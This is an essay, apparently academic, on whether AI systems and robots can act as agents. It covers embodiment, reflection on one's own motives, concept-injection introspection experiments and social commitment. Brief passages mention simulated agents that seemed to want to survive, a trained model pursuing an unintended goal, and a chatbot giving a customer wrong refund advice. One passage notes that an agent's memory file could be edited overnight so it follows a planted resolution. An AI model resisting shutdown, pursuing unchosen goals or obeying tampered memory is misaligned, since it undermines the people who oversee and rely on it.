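Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), asks whether artificial systems have a real contrast between doing something and having it happen to them, as a person does between raising an arm and having a nurse lift it. Philosophers can ask which of a person's movements are actions because they take for granted that people can act. We first have to ask whether a machine can act, because if it can't, none of its movements are actions, however purposeful they look.

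Some contrast between a system's outputs is easy to find. Wong, for example, compares an output that a system produces because of what it has learned with one caused by a circuit fault. He adds that being able to tell them apart does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense. A vending machine may drop a can because someone paid or because someone kicked it, and we don't conclude that it acts when someone pays.

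The contrast would mean more if it made a difference inside the system, as it does in many animals. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to the sensory systems, which can then predict how the movement will feel. In Miller's example, she turns her head and expects to feel her hair move against her neck, so she does not mistake it for the touch of another creature.

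An engineer can build something similar into a robot arm. If the controller commands a joint to turn 10 degrees and the joint's sensor measures 14, something else, perhaps a person's hand, caused the other 4. The controller can then respond to the push separately from the movement it commanded. But some factory robots already stop when they detect an unexpected push, and that hardly makes them agents. Distinguishing its own movements from those caused by something else helps a system act, but it doesn't seem to be enough for agency.

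Wong does not assume that action requires a body. People also act mentally, as when they work through a problem instead of having the answer pop into their heads. He sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have mental agency without first acquiring bodily agency. He doubted that ChatGPT had it, partly because it did poorly on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. That reason has since weakened. Barandiaran and Almendros note that progress on the puzzles was so fast that harder versions came out in March and July 2025.

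### A sense of embodiment

Miller distinguishes being a body, having a body and being embodied. A thinking thing is a body if it is a connected piece of matter. It has a body if it can also sense the outside world, and it is embodied if it can also directly control some object in that world. She then asks how much of this an agent needs.

1. To act intentionally is to do something with an expectation of what will result. A basketball player who aims at the basket and hits a friend in the face did not hit the friend intentionally.
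2. An agent learns what to expect, and so which action will serve its goals, by comparing its expectations with what happens.
3. This comparison requires feedback from something outside the agent. If the agent's own mind produced the result, as in a dream, there would be no difference between expecting it and getting it.
4. An agent must therefore be able to affect something outside itself and sense the result.

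The outside world does not have to be physical. Miller thinks a brain in a vat could be an agent without being embodied, because the simulated world it was wired to would give it feedback it had not produced. The brain would still have a sense of embodiment, which she considers necessary.

She sometimes describes that sense as a belief that one is embodied, which is more than her argument supports. A bacterium gets feedback on its swimming by comparing sugar levels from moment to moment, but it has no beliefs about its body. Feedback doesn't have to be a bodily feeling either, since someone whose hand is numb after an injection can still pick up a cup by watching the hand.

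Miller's claim about feedback from outside also has exceptions. Someone who adds 48 and 37 in their head and gets 75 can discover the mistake by adding them again another way, without looking at anything. Miller leaves out purely mental actions, but they suggest that a mind can check some of its own work. Her condition is more convincing for actions that change the world than for action in general.

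A language-model agent can meet this requirement in a modest way. When the train-booking agent's ticket purchase failed, an error message from outside the model changed what the agent did next. Miller accepts that some AI models are already low-level agents. She thinks agency comes in degrees, and that better senses and more control over the physical world would give models more of it.

### Acting while paralysed

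People with locked-in syndrome are almost completely paralysed but can still think, see and hear, and most can communicate with eye movements and assistive technology. Suppose a woman with this condition spells out a message by looking at letters on a screen, telling her lawyer to sell her house. Although the lawyer signs the papers, it is the woman who sells the house. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls this a proxy action. Another example is a spokesperson making a statement for a president.

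If the woman instead moved a robot arm through a device that read her brain signals, Miller would count the arm as part of what makes her embodied, because Miller does not require the parts of a body to be attached to each other. David Armstrong went further and suggested that a person's body is whatever objects they directly control.

A harder case is someone who cannot move even her eyes and has no such device. By Miller's definitions, she has a body but is not embodied, and she is not a full agent because she can't affect anything outside herself. That seems wrong, because she could still decide to forgive her brother, or compose a poem and reject a line that doesn't scan.

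Such cases are good evidence that acting does not require moving one's own limbs, but much weaker evidence that something that never had a body could act. The woman still has a living body and can feel pain, and she may have spent decades walking and picking things up before she became ill. Her case therefore doesn't settle whether acting requires integration or a felt body.

### One model as a chatbot, in a browser and in a robot arm

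Barandiaran and Almendros find three things in language models that partly take the place of a body. The first is the training text, which was written by people with bodies and preserves much of the structure of their experience. A model can therefore produce good advice about carrying a wet glass without ever having carried one. But the text records what happened when people moved, and it gives the model no feedback on its own outputs.

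The hardware that runs a language model is physical and uses a great deal of energy and raw material, but it is a poor substitute for a body because the model normally neither senses nor controls it. Digital interfaces are closer to a body. Barandiaran and Almendros say that tools such as web browsers and programming consoles define the "bodies" and environments of language-model agents. A model can use these tools to change something and receive the result.

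Giving the same model different interfaces shows what each one adds. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra operating both software and a robot arm. OpenAI released videos of it formatting legal documents and navigating the Texas motor vehicle department's website. An OpenAI employee then connected it to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model made five attempts, and Williams found the result astonishingly good.

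| Set-up | What the model can change | What it receives in return |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | What the user reads | The user's next message |
| Web browser | Forms, bookings and files | The page as it looks after each step |
| Robot arm | Objects within reach | Images of the result, if there is a camera |

Moving from the chatbot to the browser makes the bigger difference to how far the model counts as an agent. A chatbot affects the world through a person, who can ignore or correct its advice. With a browser, the model changes things directly, so it comes closer to meeting Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry. It also has to cope with its own mistakes. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

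The robot arm adds physical effects, including the possibility of injuring someone. It also makes failures harder to notice, because a website usually displays an error message, whereas a dry brush leaves no mark. But the user still sets the task, and breaking the arm does not damage the model. There seems to be no reason to count painting a picture of a bridge with a brush as an action if drawing one in design software is not.

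### Software that can change machines

Engineers design computers so that one machine can run many programs and one program can run on many machines. Jaeger thinks this separation of software from hardware prevents algorithms from acting as organisms do. Someone can store a program, erase it and load it again without changing how it works, and the program hardly depends on the physical details of the chip.

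In a cell, the code and the machinery that reads it produce each other, so they are not separate in the way a computer's software and hardware are. DNA resembles software in that it specifies the sequence of building blocks in the cell's proteins, but the cell needs some of those same proteins to read the DNA. How the proteins fold also depends on the state of the whole cell, and the DNA contains no instructions for that.

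Jaeger argues that putting an algorithm in a robot does not remove the difference between the algorithm and an organism. The robot's cameras turn light into numbers and its motors turn numbers into movement, but people supplied the parts and the rules for connecting them. A bacterium makes its own receptors and flagella. To be embodied in the same way, an algorithm would have to build its own hardware to serve its own goals, which Jaeger does not expect any time soon, if ever.

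Jaeger is right that computers separate software from hardware and organisms do not, but it is less clear why this difference should matter to action. Suppose a woman who has lost a hand gets an electric one. Sensors detect signals from the muscles in her forearm, and a small computer translates them into finger movements. Other people supplied the hand and the rules, but she is still the one who picks up her cup. Jaeger could reply that the rest of her body makes itself. It does, but his argument then depends on self-maintenance, and the separation of software from hardware adds little.

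Separating the model from the body it controls makes it harder to say what is acting. One model can control a thousand robot arms today and a different thousand tomorrow, and we could describe this as one agent or as a thousand.

### Large and small worlds

Jaeger's other argument uses a distinction from Leonard Savage's 1954 work on decisions under uncertainty. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point and goal, and a limited set of possible steps. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and one first has to work out what the problem is. Jaeger claims that organisms live in a large world and algorithms in a small one.

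Defining a problem requires deciding what is relevant. An algorithm could search for the relevant facts, but it would need to limit the search, and setting a sensible limit already requires some idea of what is relevant. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. A bacterium does not need to search because it has evolved mechanisms that respond differently to food and poison. Jaeger thinks that algorithms can't determine what is relevant because nothing is relevant to something that does not have to stay alive.

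The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an older version of this argument in 1972, when he held that human understanding comes from skilful bodily engagement with the world and that no set of explicit rules could capture it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a kind of truce that followed, in which machines could win at games whose rules programmers could specify, while open conversation, humour and a trip to the grocer's would remain human. Language models ended this division by conversing freely and explaining jokes without having bodies. Dreyfus could reply that they learned from text written by people who have bodies. The trip to the grocer's is a better test of his view, and robots are beginning to manage tasks a little like it.

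Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, connected Astra to a humanoid robot in a kitchen new to the system. Astra could call on ready-made skills, such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer, and it received the outcome of each attempt. In one demonstration, the user asked for some forgotten medicine that was out of the robot's sight, without saying where it was. The system located it using stored images of the room. The medicine was hidden from the system, contrary to Jaeger's claim that nothing in an algorithm's small world is ever hidden from it.

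Receiving everything as numbers in a fixed format does not make the robot's problems well defined, though he could argue that it keeps the robot's world small. The human eye also has a fixed set of receptor cells. Another of the requests was to throw away the bad cartons of milk, and a photograph of a kitchen does not show which ones have gone bad.

A demonstration does not show how often a system succeeds. Figure, a Californian robotics company, published a larger test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, the company's humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes from which it had collected no training data. 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports 237 successes in 420 trials, or 56%. A comparable model that had not first trained on Figure's data about human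 behaviour succeeded 9% of the time.

These are Figure's own results, without independent peer review. The test was strict in one respect, because a robot had to finish the whole task to succeed, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. By contrast, *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gave partial credit for each completed step, and reports that its robot scored 82.5% on long tasks with unfamiliar objects, against 47.5% for the baseline. Figure's test was easier in another respect, because the company chose the three tasks and had already trained the robots on them elsewhere. The beds and towels were unfamiliar, but the robots did not have to work out what needed doing.

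Many such robots run on vision-language-action models. A developer starts with a model trained on images and text, then trains it further to produce movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the result as

π(A_t | o_t)

where o_t is what the robot observes at time t (camera images, an instruction and usually the positions of its joints) and A_t is a short sequence of movements. The policy π gives the probability of each possible sequence. Kadam and Parsa found evidence that some models with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene.

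*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar contrast. On familiar tasks, a model called π0.5 took meat off a grill in every attempt and closed a jar in 87% of attempts, but it never managed to place cups. On unfamiliar tasks, its success rate averaged 24%. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, the roboticist Alper Canberk asks whether a robot is learning general structure or "simply exploiting familiarity". A model that is exploiting familiarity has mastered something like a small world. These failures give Jaeger's argument some support, but he claimed that algorithms could never deal with a large world, and succeeding even half the time in strangers' homes is evidence against that.

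Most vision-language-action models also use only current observations. If the robot drops a towel, the next image contains a towel on the floor, but the input doesn't show whether the robot dropped it or a child threw it there. The model may well pick the towel up, but it has no record of what it was trying to do. Even with cameras, joint sensors and hands, it therefore can't make the comparison between aim and result that Miller considers essential to agency. Astra was better able to make this comparison because it received the outcome of each skill it used, and it would have had the same advantage operating a browser.

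Jaeger could give up the claim that algorithms can't deal with ill-defined problems and still insist that nothing is relevant to the robot itself. The robot fetched the medicine, but the medicine mattered only to the user. A delivery driver may not care about the medicine he brings either, but he cares about his wages, and the robot has nothing comparable at stake. This objection is again about self-maintenance, and giving the robot a better body would not resolve it.

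## Reflection on one's own reasons and commitments

A delivery driver who works only for his wages can ask himself whether that is a good enough reason to keep the job. He may decide that it is, or he may dislike caring so much about money and try to change. Harry Frankfurt, Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard gave influential modern accounts of this capacity. A machine would mainly need a representation of its own motives to meet Frankfurt's standard, a stable self over time to meet Bratman's, and the power to reject its motives to meet Korsgaard's.

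### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires, such as a smoker's wish for a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as her wish not to want one. He thought that a person must also have "second-order volitions", meaning that she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Suppose a doctor wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. He has a second-order desire to feel the craving, but no second-order volition that it move him to act.

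Frankfurt then compared two people with the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in, he feels that something other than himself has moved him. The other addict may feel torn too, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt called him a "wanton" and denied that he is a person. Frankfurt also counted animals and very young children as wantons.

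For Frankfurt, having free will means having the will one wants. The unwilling addict lacks it because he acts on a desire he wants to resist, and the wanton lacks it because he has no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt added a willing addict, who is glad to have his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. He can't resist the drug either, but Frankfurt held him responsible for taking it. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends this verdict. Both addicts lack control over what they do, but they differ in whether taking the drug expresses who they are.

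A wanton can still reason well about how to get what he wants. The train-booking agent may be like this, since it can compare trains carefully without considering whether finding a cheap one is worth doing. To be more than a wanton, it would have to represent its own motives and have preferences among them that could affect what it does. Writing "I wish I were less eager to please" would not be enough, because the sentence might be unrelated to any eagerness inside the system.

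Critics ask why a second-order desire should represent what a person really wants any more than a first-order one does. If a desire must be backed by a higher desire, the higher one seems to need backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire, but he did not fully explain why that decision has authority. An engineer who added a component to rank a machine's goals would face the same question, because the ranking would depend on some further goal.

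### Bratman on plans

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) starts from the fact that people settle practical questions in advance with partial plans. Suppose a woman decides in March to visit her sister in June. She no longer has to decide whether to go. Her plan now requires her to work out the details, such as which train to take, and it rules out a conference in Madrid that week. She shouldn't reconsider the visit every morning, though she should if her sister falls ill.

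A machine would therefore need a state that lasts, guides later steps and resists reconsideration unless something important changes. A forecast of its own behaviour would not be enough. Language models have something like this on a very small scale. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing a rhyming couplet, represented possible rhyme words before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed the planned word or injected another, the second line changed.

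Over longer tasks, a model's plan usually has to be in the text that the model reads at each step. People also keep their plans in diaries, so this doesn't by itself rule out commitment. But the model has to treat the written plan as settling some questions about what to do. If it weighs every option afresh at each step, the plan is only one more piece of information.

### Korsgaard on principles

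In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard described a reason as a kind of "reflective success". We can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and it gives us a reason only if we endorse it. In her later work, she argued that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles they endorse. For example, someone who keeps a secret because she thinks friends should be able to trust each other is governing her impulses, which makes her more of a unified agent than someone who keeps or tells secrets depending on which impulse is stronger that day.

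To reflect on its own reasons, a machine would need to be able to refuse to act on a motive because that motive conflicts with a principle. Chatbots already cite principles when they turn down requests, but their developers may have trained both the refusal and the explanation. Human principles also come partly from upbringing, so an outside origin does not disqualify a principle. The system's ability to examine a principle and give it up for a good reason matters more than where the principle came from.

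The philosopher Fritz McDonald argued in 2010 that Korsgaard's account leaves too little room for responsibility for immoral or imprudent acts. If being an agent means acting on sound principles, a man who betrays his friend for money hardly seems to have acted, and it is then unclear whom to blame. McDonald thought Frankfurt's view offered a better basis for responsibility.

### Acting without reflection

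None of this is a good reason to make reflection a condition of agency in general, since dogs and young children act without it. Even Frankfurt's wantons act on their desires, and Korsgaard herself thinks animals act on instinctive principles.

A machine that can't reflect may therefore still act. Reflection matters more to whether a machine could be responsible for its actions, as suggested by Keshet's demand that an agent have commitments it can answer for.

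### Whether a learner can be responsible for its aims

In a 2026 talk, Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, asked whether an agent built on reinforcement learning could deserve praise, blame or punishment. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The reward function specifies what the agent seeks for its own sake. A designer or biology has to fix it before learning can start.
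2. Suppose cheese is worth 10 and grapes are worth nothing. The agent might get grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese.
3. Learning cannot correct the reward function, because the reward function is the standard by which learning counts as improvement.
4. An agent with a bad reward function therefore cannot knowingly and competently choose good actions instead, and cannot learn better aims.
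5. Intuitively, it is not responsible for the bad things it does.

Sripada considers several possible solutions. Giving the agent a larger world doesn't change its aims, and adding randomness only makes it less predictable. A higher-order reward function could select among lower ones, but it would itself be fixed, which leads to a regress like the one Frankfurt's account faces.

A more promising idea is to reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires. It might start out willing to deceive people for its own benefit, ask whether everyone could act on that principle, and abandon the principle when it concludes that they couldn't. But a designer could equally reward an agent for doing whatever serves its selfish interests. That agent could reach the same conclusion by the same moral reasoning, but the conclusion would give it no motive to stop deceiving people.

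Sripada also considers whether agents with different aims might converge, as Bayesian learners who start with different degrees of belief tend to agree once they have enough evidence. He replies that degrees of belief correspond to the values an agent learns for its actions, which do change. The reward function corresponds to the rule for scoring how accurate the beliefs are, and evidence does not change that rule.

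Sripada thinks it plausible that human beings are reinforcement learners too, though he treats this as an open empirical question. In one of his examples, a child enjoys his father's company and displays of athletic skill, becomes attached to the Detroit Lions football team, and from then on finds their wins rewarding in themselves. Experience has given the child something new to care about, but Sripada thinks the innate basis for such attachments was fixed in advance. If people work like this, his argument implies that they are not truly responsible either, and it would give us no reason to treat machines differently from ourselves.

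Frankfurt would probably deny that fixed aims rule out responsibility, since he holds that a willing addict is responsible for an action he can't avoid. Everyday judgements partly support him. A loving mother may be unable to knowingly and competently choose to starve her child, but she still deserves credit for feeding it. Sripada's intuition is stronger when the agent's aims are bad, though people will disagree about whether someone who could never have cared about his victims is less to blame.

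The argument also fits language models less well than it fits the cheese-seeker. Developers use a reward function to train a model, but it normally isn't running when someone uses the finished model. Training can also produce goals that nobody chose, as the model that fetched a useless key suggests, so a capable model may well choose "grapes" even if its training rewarded only "cheese". This weakens the second step, but it doesn't mean the model can revise its aims. A model with frozen weights can't retrain itself, and if someone else retrains it, they decide what to reward.

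### Testing whether models can report their own states

Reflecting on a motive requires some access to it, and researchers have begun to test whether language models have access to their internal states. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment, which uses a four-step method called concept injection. It announced the experiment in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025), and Lindsey (2026) gives the details in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

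1. The researcher asks the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and records its internal activity just before it answers. Subtracting the average activity for other words leaves a pattern that represents dust.
2. The researcher tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. While the model processes the question and answers, the researcher adds the dust pattern to its activity.
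4. The trial is a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought, does so before mentioning dust, and identifies the concept correctly.

The requirement about order matters because a model that had already started writing about dust could infer the injection from its own words. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with an actual rate of up to about 3%. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Some of the failures were strange. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

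Another of Lindsey's experiments tests more directly whether a model regards its actions as its own. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later disowned it as an accident. When he also injected the activity pattern for "bread" into the model before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It evidently used a record of its earlier internal state to judge whether it had meant to say the word. The model was wrong to accept the word as intentional, since it had not chosen to say "bread" in either case.

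Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the most effective layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections, counting only coherent replies, and gave no false alarms in 30 control trials. But it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

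Even that conclusion may be too generous. At one of the settings that worked well, the injections also led Qwen to claim that it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported injected thoughts in these trials. Even when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt changes from injections.

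Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation of one's own state as a state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold. The report would often be right, but the program would understand its own state no better than a smoke alarm does. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about animals. Some behaviour seemed to show an animal monitoring its own uncertainty, but critics offered simpler explanations.

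Other results suggest that models may detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a signal of injection in a model's middle layers that weakened before the model produced any words. It also cites an experiment in which suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Detection also varies greatly by concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others.

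These experiments are fairly good evidence that some models can detect unusual internal activity, at least when asked to look for it. Newer models may do better, since the most capable ones Lindsey tested generally performed best. But knowing what one wants requires much more than noticing an injected pattern for "dust", and deciding whether to keep wanting it requires even more.

### Whether stated preferences are stable

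Some studies have tested models' knowledge of their own preferences more directly. Singh and colleagues describe work by Plunkett and others, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models reported these weights accurately when asked. Lederman and Mahowald cite a similar result, in which models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. The models' answers matched their behaviour in both studies, but the models may have learned facts about themselves without being able to observe a motive as it influenced a decision.

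Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that models' stated preferences between many pairs of outcomes were surprisingly consistent, and more so in larger models. A chooser who prefers trains to buses and buses to planes should also prefer trains to planes, and the larger models broke this rule less often.

On the other side, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the cultural preferences models express vary widely with the format of the question. Small changes in wording can have large effects even on trivial choices. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% after "Name a word", 21% after "Say a word" and 2.4% after "Pick a random word".

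Findings that a model's choices are consistent and findings that they are not can both be correct, because the choices may be consistent across hundreds of questions in one format and then shift when the format changes. People's answers also shift with wording, but a person who gives two incompatible answers can notice the conflict and decide which one she stands by. Studies that ask each question in a separate conversation can't show whether a model would do this, because the model has no access to its other answers.

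A model's statements about its values would be weak evidence even if they never varied. A model that describes its motives may only be imitating human writing, as with the simulated agents that seemed to want to survive. Developers also train models to describe themselves in particular ways. Lindsey points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because of its training, without having inspected anything. If we ask a model whether it endorses its wish to be helpful, we should expect it to answer that it does, whether or not it has such a wish.

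A better test would adapt concept injection. Researchers would find the internal state that makes a model favour cheap trains, strengthen it, and ask the model what it cares about. If its description changed before it had made any choices, the description would depend on the motive itself. To test for something like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, they could see whether the model objected to the stronger motive and tried to act against it.

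### Which part of the system would be reflecting

When a language model reflects on its own reasons, there are several candidates for what is doing the reflecting, a question that rarely arises with a person. Suppose an AI booking agent buys a nonrefundable ticket, the user complains, and the agent writes that from now on it will always check the refund rules first.

| Candidate for the self | How long it lasts | Whether it keeps Monday's resolution |
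|---|---|---|
| The weights | Until someone retrains or deletes them | No, because the conversation didn't change them |
| One conversation | Until it ends | Yes, but perhaps only for an hour |
| The character presented to users | Across many conversations, and perhaps across models | Only if developers train the habit in |
| The model with a written memory | As long as someone keeps the file | Yes, if it reads the file and follows it |

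The weights last longest, but they seem a poor candidate for the self. The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, and one may produce a resolution to check refund rules while another produces a resolution to stop bothering people about them. If the weights were the self, that self would have made incompatible resolutions without being able to notice.

During a conversation, an artificial system can detect contradictions in what it has said, because everything said so far is in the text. It could also briefly meet Frankfurt's standard if it represented one of its motives and preferred not to act on it. On Bratman's account, it could be a planning agent only for the length of the task.

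When users ask what an assistant wants, they usually mean the character. Lindsey's results suggest that the later training that shapes this character also affects how a model reports on itself. He compared the public models with variants that had the same initial training but had learned to avoid refusals. Some of these variants often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Models with only the initial training showed no net ability to detect injections. The character can have lasting commitments, such as a habit of honesty, but it can't adopt a new one and still have it the next day. Its developers can change its principles between conversations, whereas Korsgaard's agent must be able to change her principles herself.

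A memory file makes lasting commitments much more plausible. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the view that a notebook someone reliably consults can count as part of their mind. If we accept this view, the agent that resolved on Monday to check refund rules is the same one that checks them on Tuesday, and its resolution does roughly what Bratman thinks a plan should do.

However, someone could edit the file on Monday night so that it says never to check refund rules. A person who found a strange resolution in her diary would probably remember that she hadn't made it. In the experiment with "bread", the model could use its earlier internal activity to judge whether a word was its own, but in a typical system none of that activity carries over to a new conversation. On Tuesday the agent would have only the file, and might follow the false resolution just as it would have followed the real one.

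## Taking part in social life

The agent that resolved to check the refund rules hadn't promised anyone that it would, so someone could change the file overnight without anyone noticing. A promise is harder to lose, because another person remembers it. Suppose Marta, a clerk at a travel agency, promises a customer that she will phone him if the railway cancels his train. He now has a claim on her. Only he can release her from the promise, and if the train is cancelled and she doesn't phone, he can demand an explanation.

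People who think that agency is social may mean any of three things.

- Upbringing: only something that grew up among other agents can be an agent. Marta learned what a promise is from people who kept or broke their promises to her.
- Answerability: an agent must be answerable to others, as Marta is to her customer.
- Attribution: being an agent consists in being treated as one, so there is no further fact about Marta that makes the treatment correct.

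A person can have had an upbringing without being answerable to anyone, as may be true of a hermit. An upbringing is also not necessary for being answerable, since companies answer to courts.

### What a chatbot's promise does

Suppose the agency's chatbot writes, "I promise to message you if your train is cancelled." A plain chatbot runs only when someone sends it a message, so the sentence changes only what the customer expects. If the harness has a scheduling tool, the model can also arrange to check the timetable on Saturday morning, and the customer will probably be told if the train is cancelled. But an alarm clock is also reliable, and nobody thinks it has promised to ring, so reliability alone doesn't show that the chatbot has made a promise.

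A promise differs from a prediction. If Marta tells a friend she will probably phone and then doesn't, she was mistaken, but if she promised to phone, she has wronged him. A chatbot can explain this difference very well, but it is less clear whether it can itself wrong someone by breaking a promise. If an agency's chatbot promises a customer a message that never comes, the chatbot may apologize, but the customer will go to the agency for his money.

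In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whose grandmother had died. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot had told him, and the tribunal remarked that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. An employer may also have to pay for a clerk's mistake, but the clerk has to face the customer too and may lose the customer's trust.

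Acting does not require being answerable to other people. A castaway who builds a raft is acting, although nobody will ever ask him why. If he counts as an agent because he could answer if asked, then his agency depends on having reasons and being able to give them, rather than on anyone asking. Being answerable to actual people matters for promising, because a promise gives a particular person the right to complain if it is broken.

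### Joint commitment and shared intentions

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert finds this right to complain in more ordinary activities. In her best-known example, two people are walking together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object, though neither promised anything. Strangers who happen to be walking side by side have no such right. Gilbert attributes the difference to a joint commitment, which the companions created together and neither can cancel alone. She thinks promises and agreements also rest on joint commitments.

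*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) summarises the psychologist Michael Tomasello's two-stage theory of how humans came to do things together in this way. In the first stage, early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they developed the ability to form a shared goal with a partner, such as killing an antelope. Each partner had a role, and both knew what anyone in that role ought to do. The second stage came much later, about 150,000 years ago, when groups grew too large for everyone to know everyone else. People then came to rely on conventions that all members of a culture knew and expected each other to know.

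Many animals coordinate without a shared goal, as people do when they run for the same shelter in a storm. Tomasello thinks chimpanzees hunt monkeys this way, with each chimpanzee wanting the monkey for itself and taking up a useful position given where the others are. After the kill, each tries to grab the meat. The primatologist Christophe Boesch, who studied chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, disagrees. He saw hunters take different roles, some driving the prey and others blocking its escape, and considered this real teamwork.

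Observations of hunts can't easily show which account is right, because both predict that hunters will be well placed. Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) therefore studied what happens when a partner stops cooperating. Children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees each took part in four activities with a human adult, who stopped at a set point in each. Some activities had a practical goal and others were games. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, for example by gesturing, but no chimpanzee did. The chimpanzees also showed no interest in the games.

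The children behaved as though the adult still had a part to play, which fits the idea of a shared goal. But the comparison included only three chimpanzees, and their partner belonged to another species. A toddler who wants the game to continue might also treat the adult as a tool that has stopped working. A later experiment by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009) tested commitment more directly. Three-year-olds reacted more often when an adult stopped playing if she had first agreed with them to play than if she had simply joined in. Two-year-olds showed no such difference.

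We can't just give a language model the same test. A plain chatbot would fail because it stops running when its partner stops writing. A companion app that sends "Are you still there?" after an hour would pass, but perhaps only because an engineer set a timer. When toddlers try to bring a partner back, their behavior is informative partly because nobody programmed them to do it and they haven't read about how partners behave.

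### What training on human text supplies

The sociologist Harry Collins made the upbringing claim about machines in *Artificial Experts* (1990), arguing that much of what people know belongs to a way of life and that they absorb it by living among others. Written rules can't replace this knowledge, because people need it to apply the rules. In his view, computers seem competent largely because their users supply what the computers lack. If a woman who is 69 inches tall converts her height with a calculator, it will display 175.26 centimetres. She will tell her doctor 175, because she knows that nobody gives their height to a tenth of a millimetre.

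Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch later distinguished actions that people can perform by repeating the same movements from actions that must vary with the social situation, such as writing a letter of condolence. Two sisters who found that they had received identical letters would be hurt, however well chosen the words were.

Language models can write two suitable letters and round heights sensibly. They have never lived in a society, so their success is strong evidence against the claim that social fluency requires a social upbringing of one's own. Collins could answer that the models depend on other people's upbringing, much as Dreyfus could answer that they depend on other people's bodies. That seems right, but it is weaker than the claim that machines can't have the competence at all.

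Text leaves out some of what happens to a child, however. A four-year-old who breaks a promise to share her sweets sees that her brother is upset, and next time he may not share his. The model is trained on accounts of thousands of such quarrels but takes part in none of them. Its later training is a little more like an upbringing, because people rate its replies and the ratings change it. But the raters are usually strangers whom it can't let down and doesn't have to live with.

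Training text also becomes outdated as a society's customs change. A person who lives in the society adapts to these changes, but a model with frozen weights can draw only on its training text and what its users tell it.

Agency in general does not require a social upbringing. Most octopuses never meet their parents and live largely alone, but they hunt, explore and get out of their tanks. Social upbringing gives a person particular abilities, such as promising, apologising and taking offence. The evidence from language models suggests that learning from text can produce the outward form of these acts, but does not settle whether it can produce anything more.

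### Degrees of social agency

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) hold that agency comes in different degrees and kinds, and that a system can have one kind without the others. They reject what they call threshold accounts, on which anything that falls below a single standard, usually based on adult human psychology, has no agency. They think it unhelpful to ask whether a chatbot has passed a threshold for real agency.

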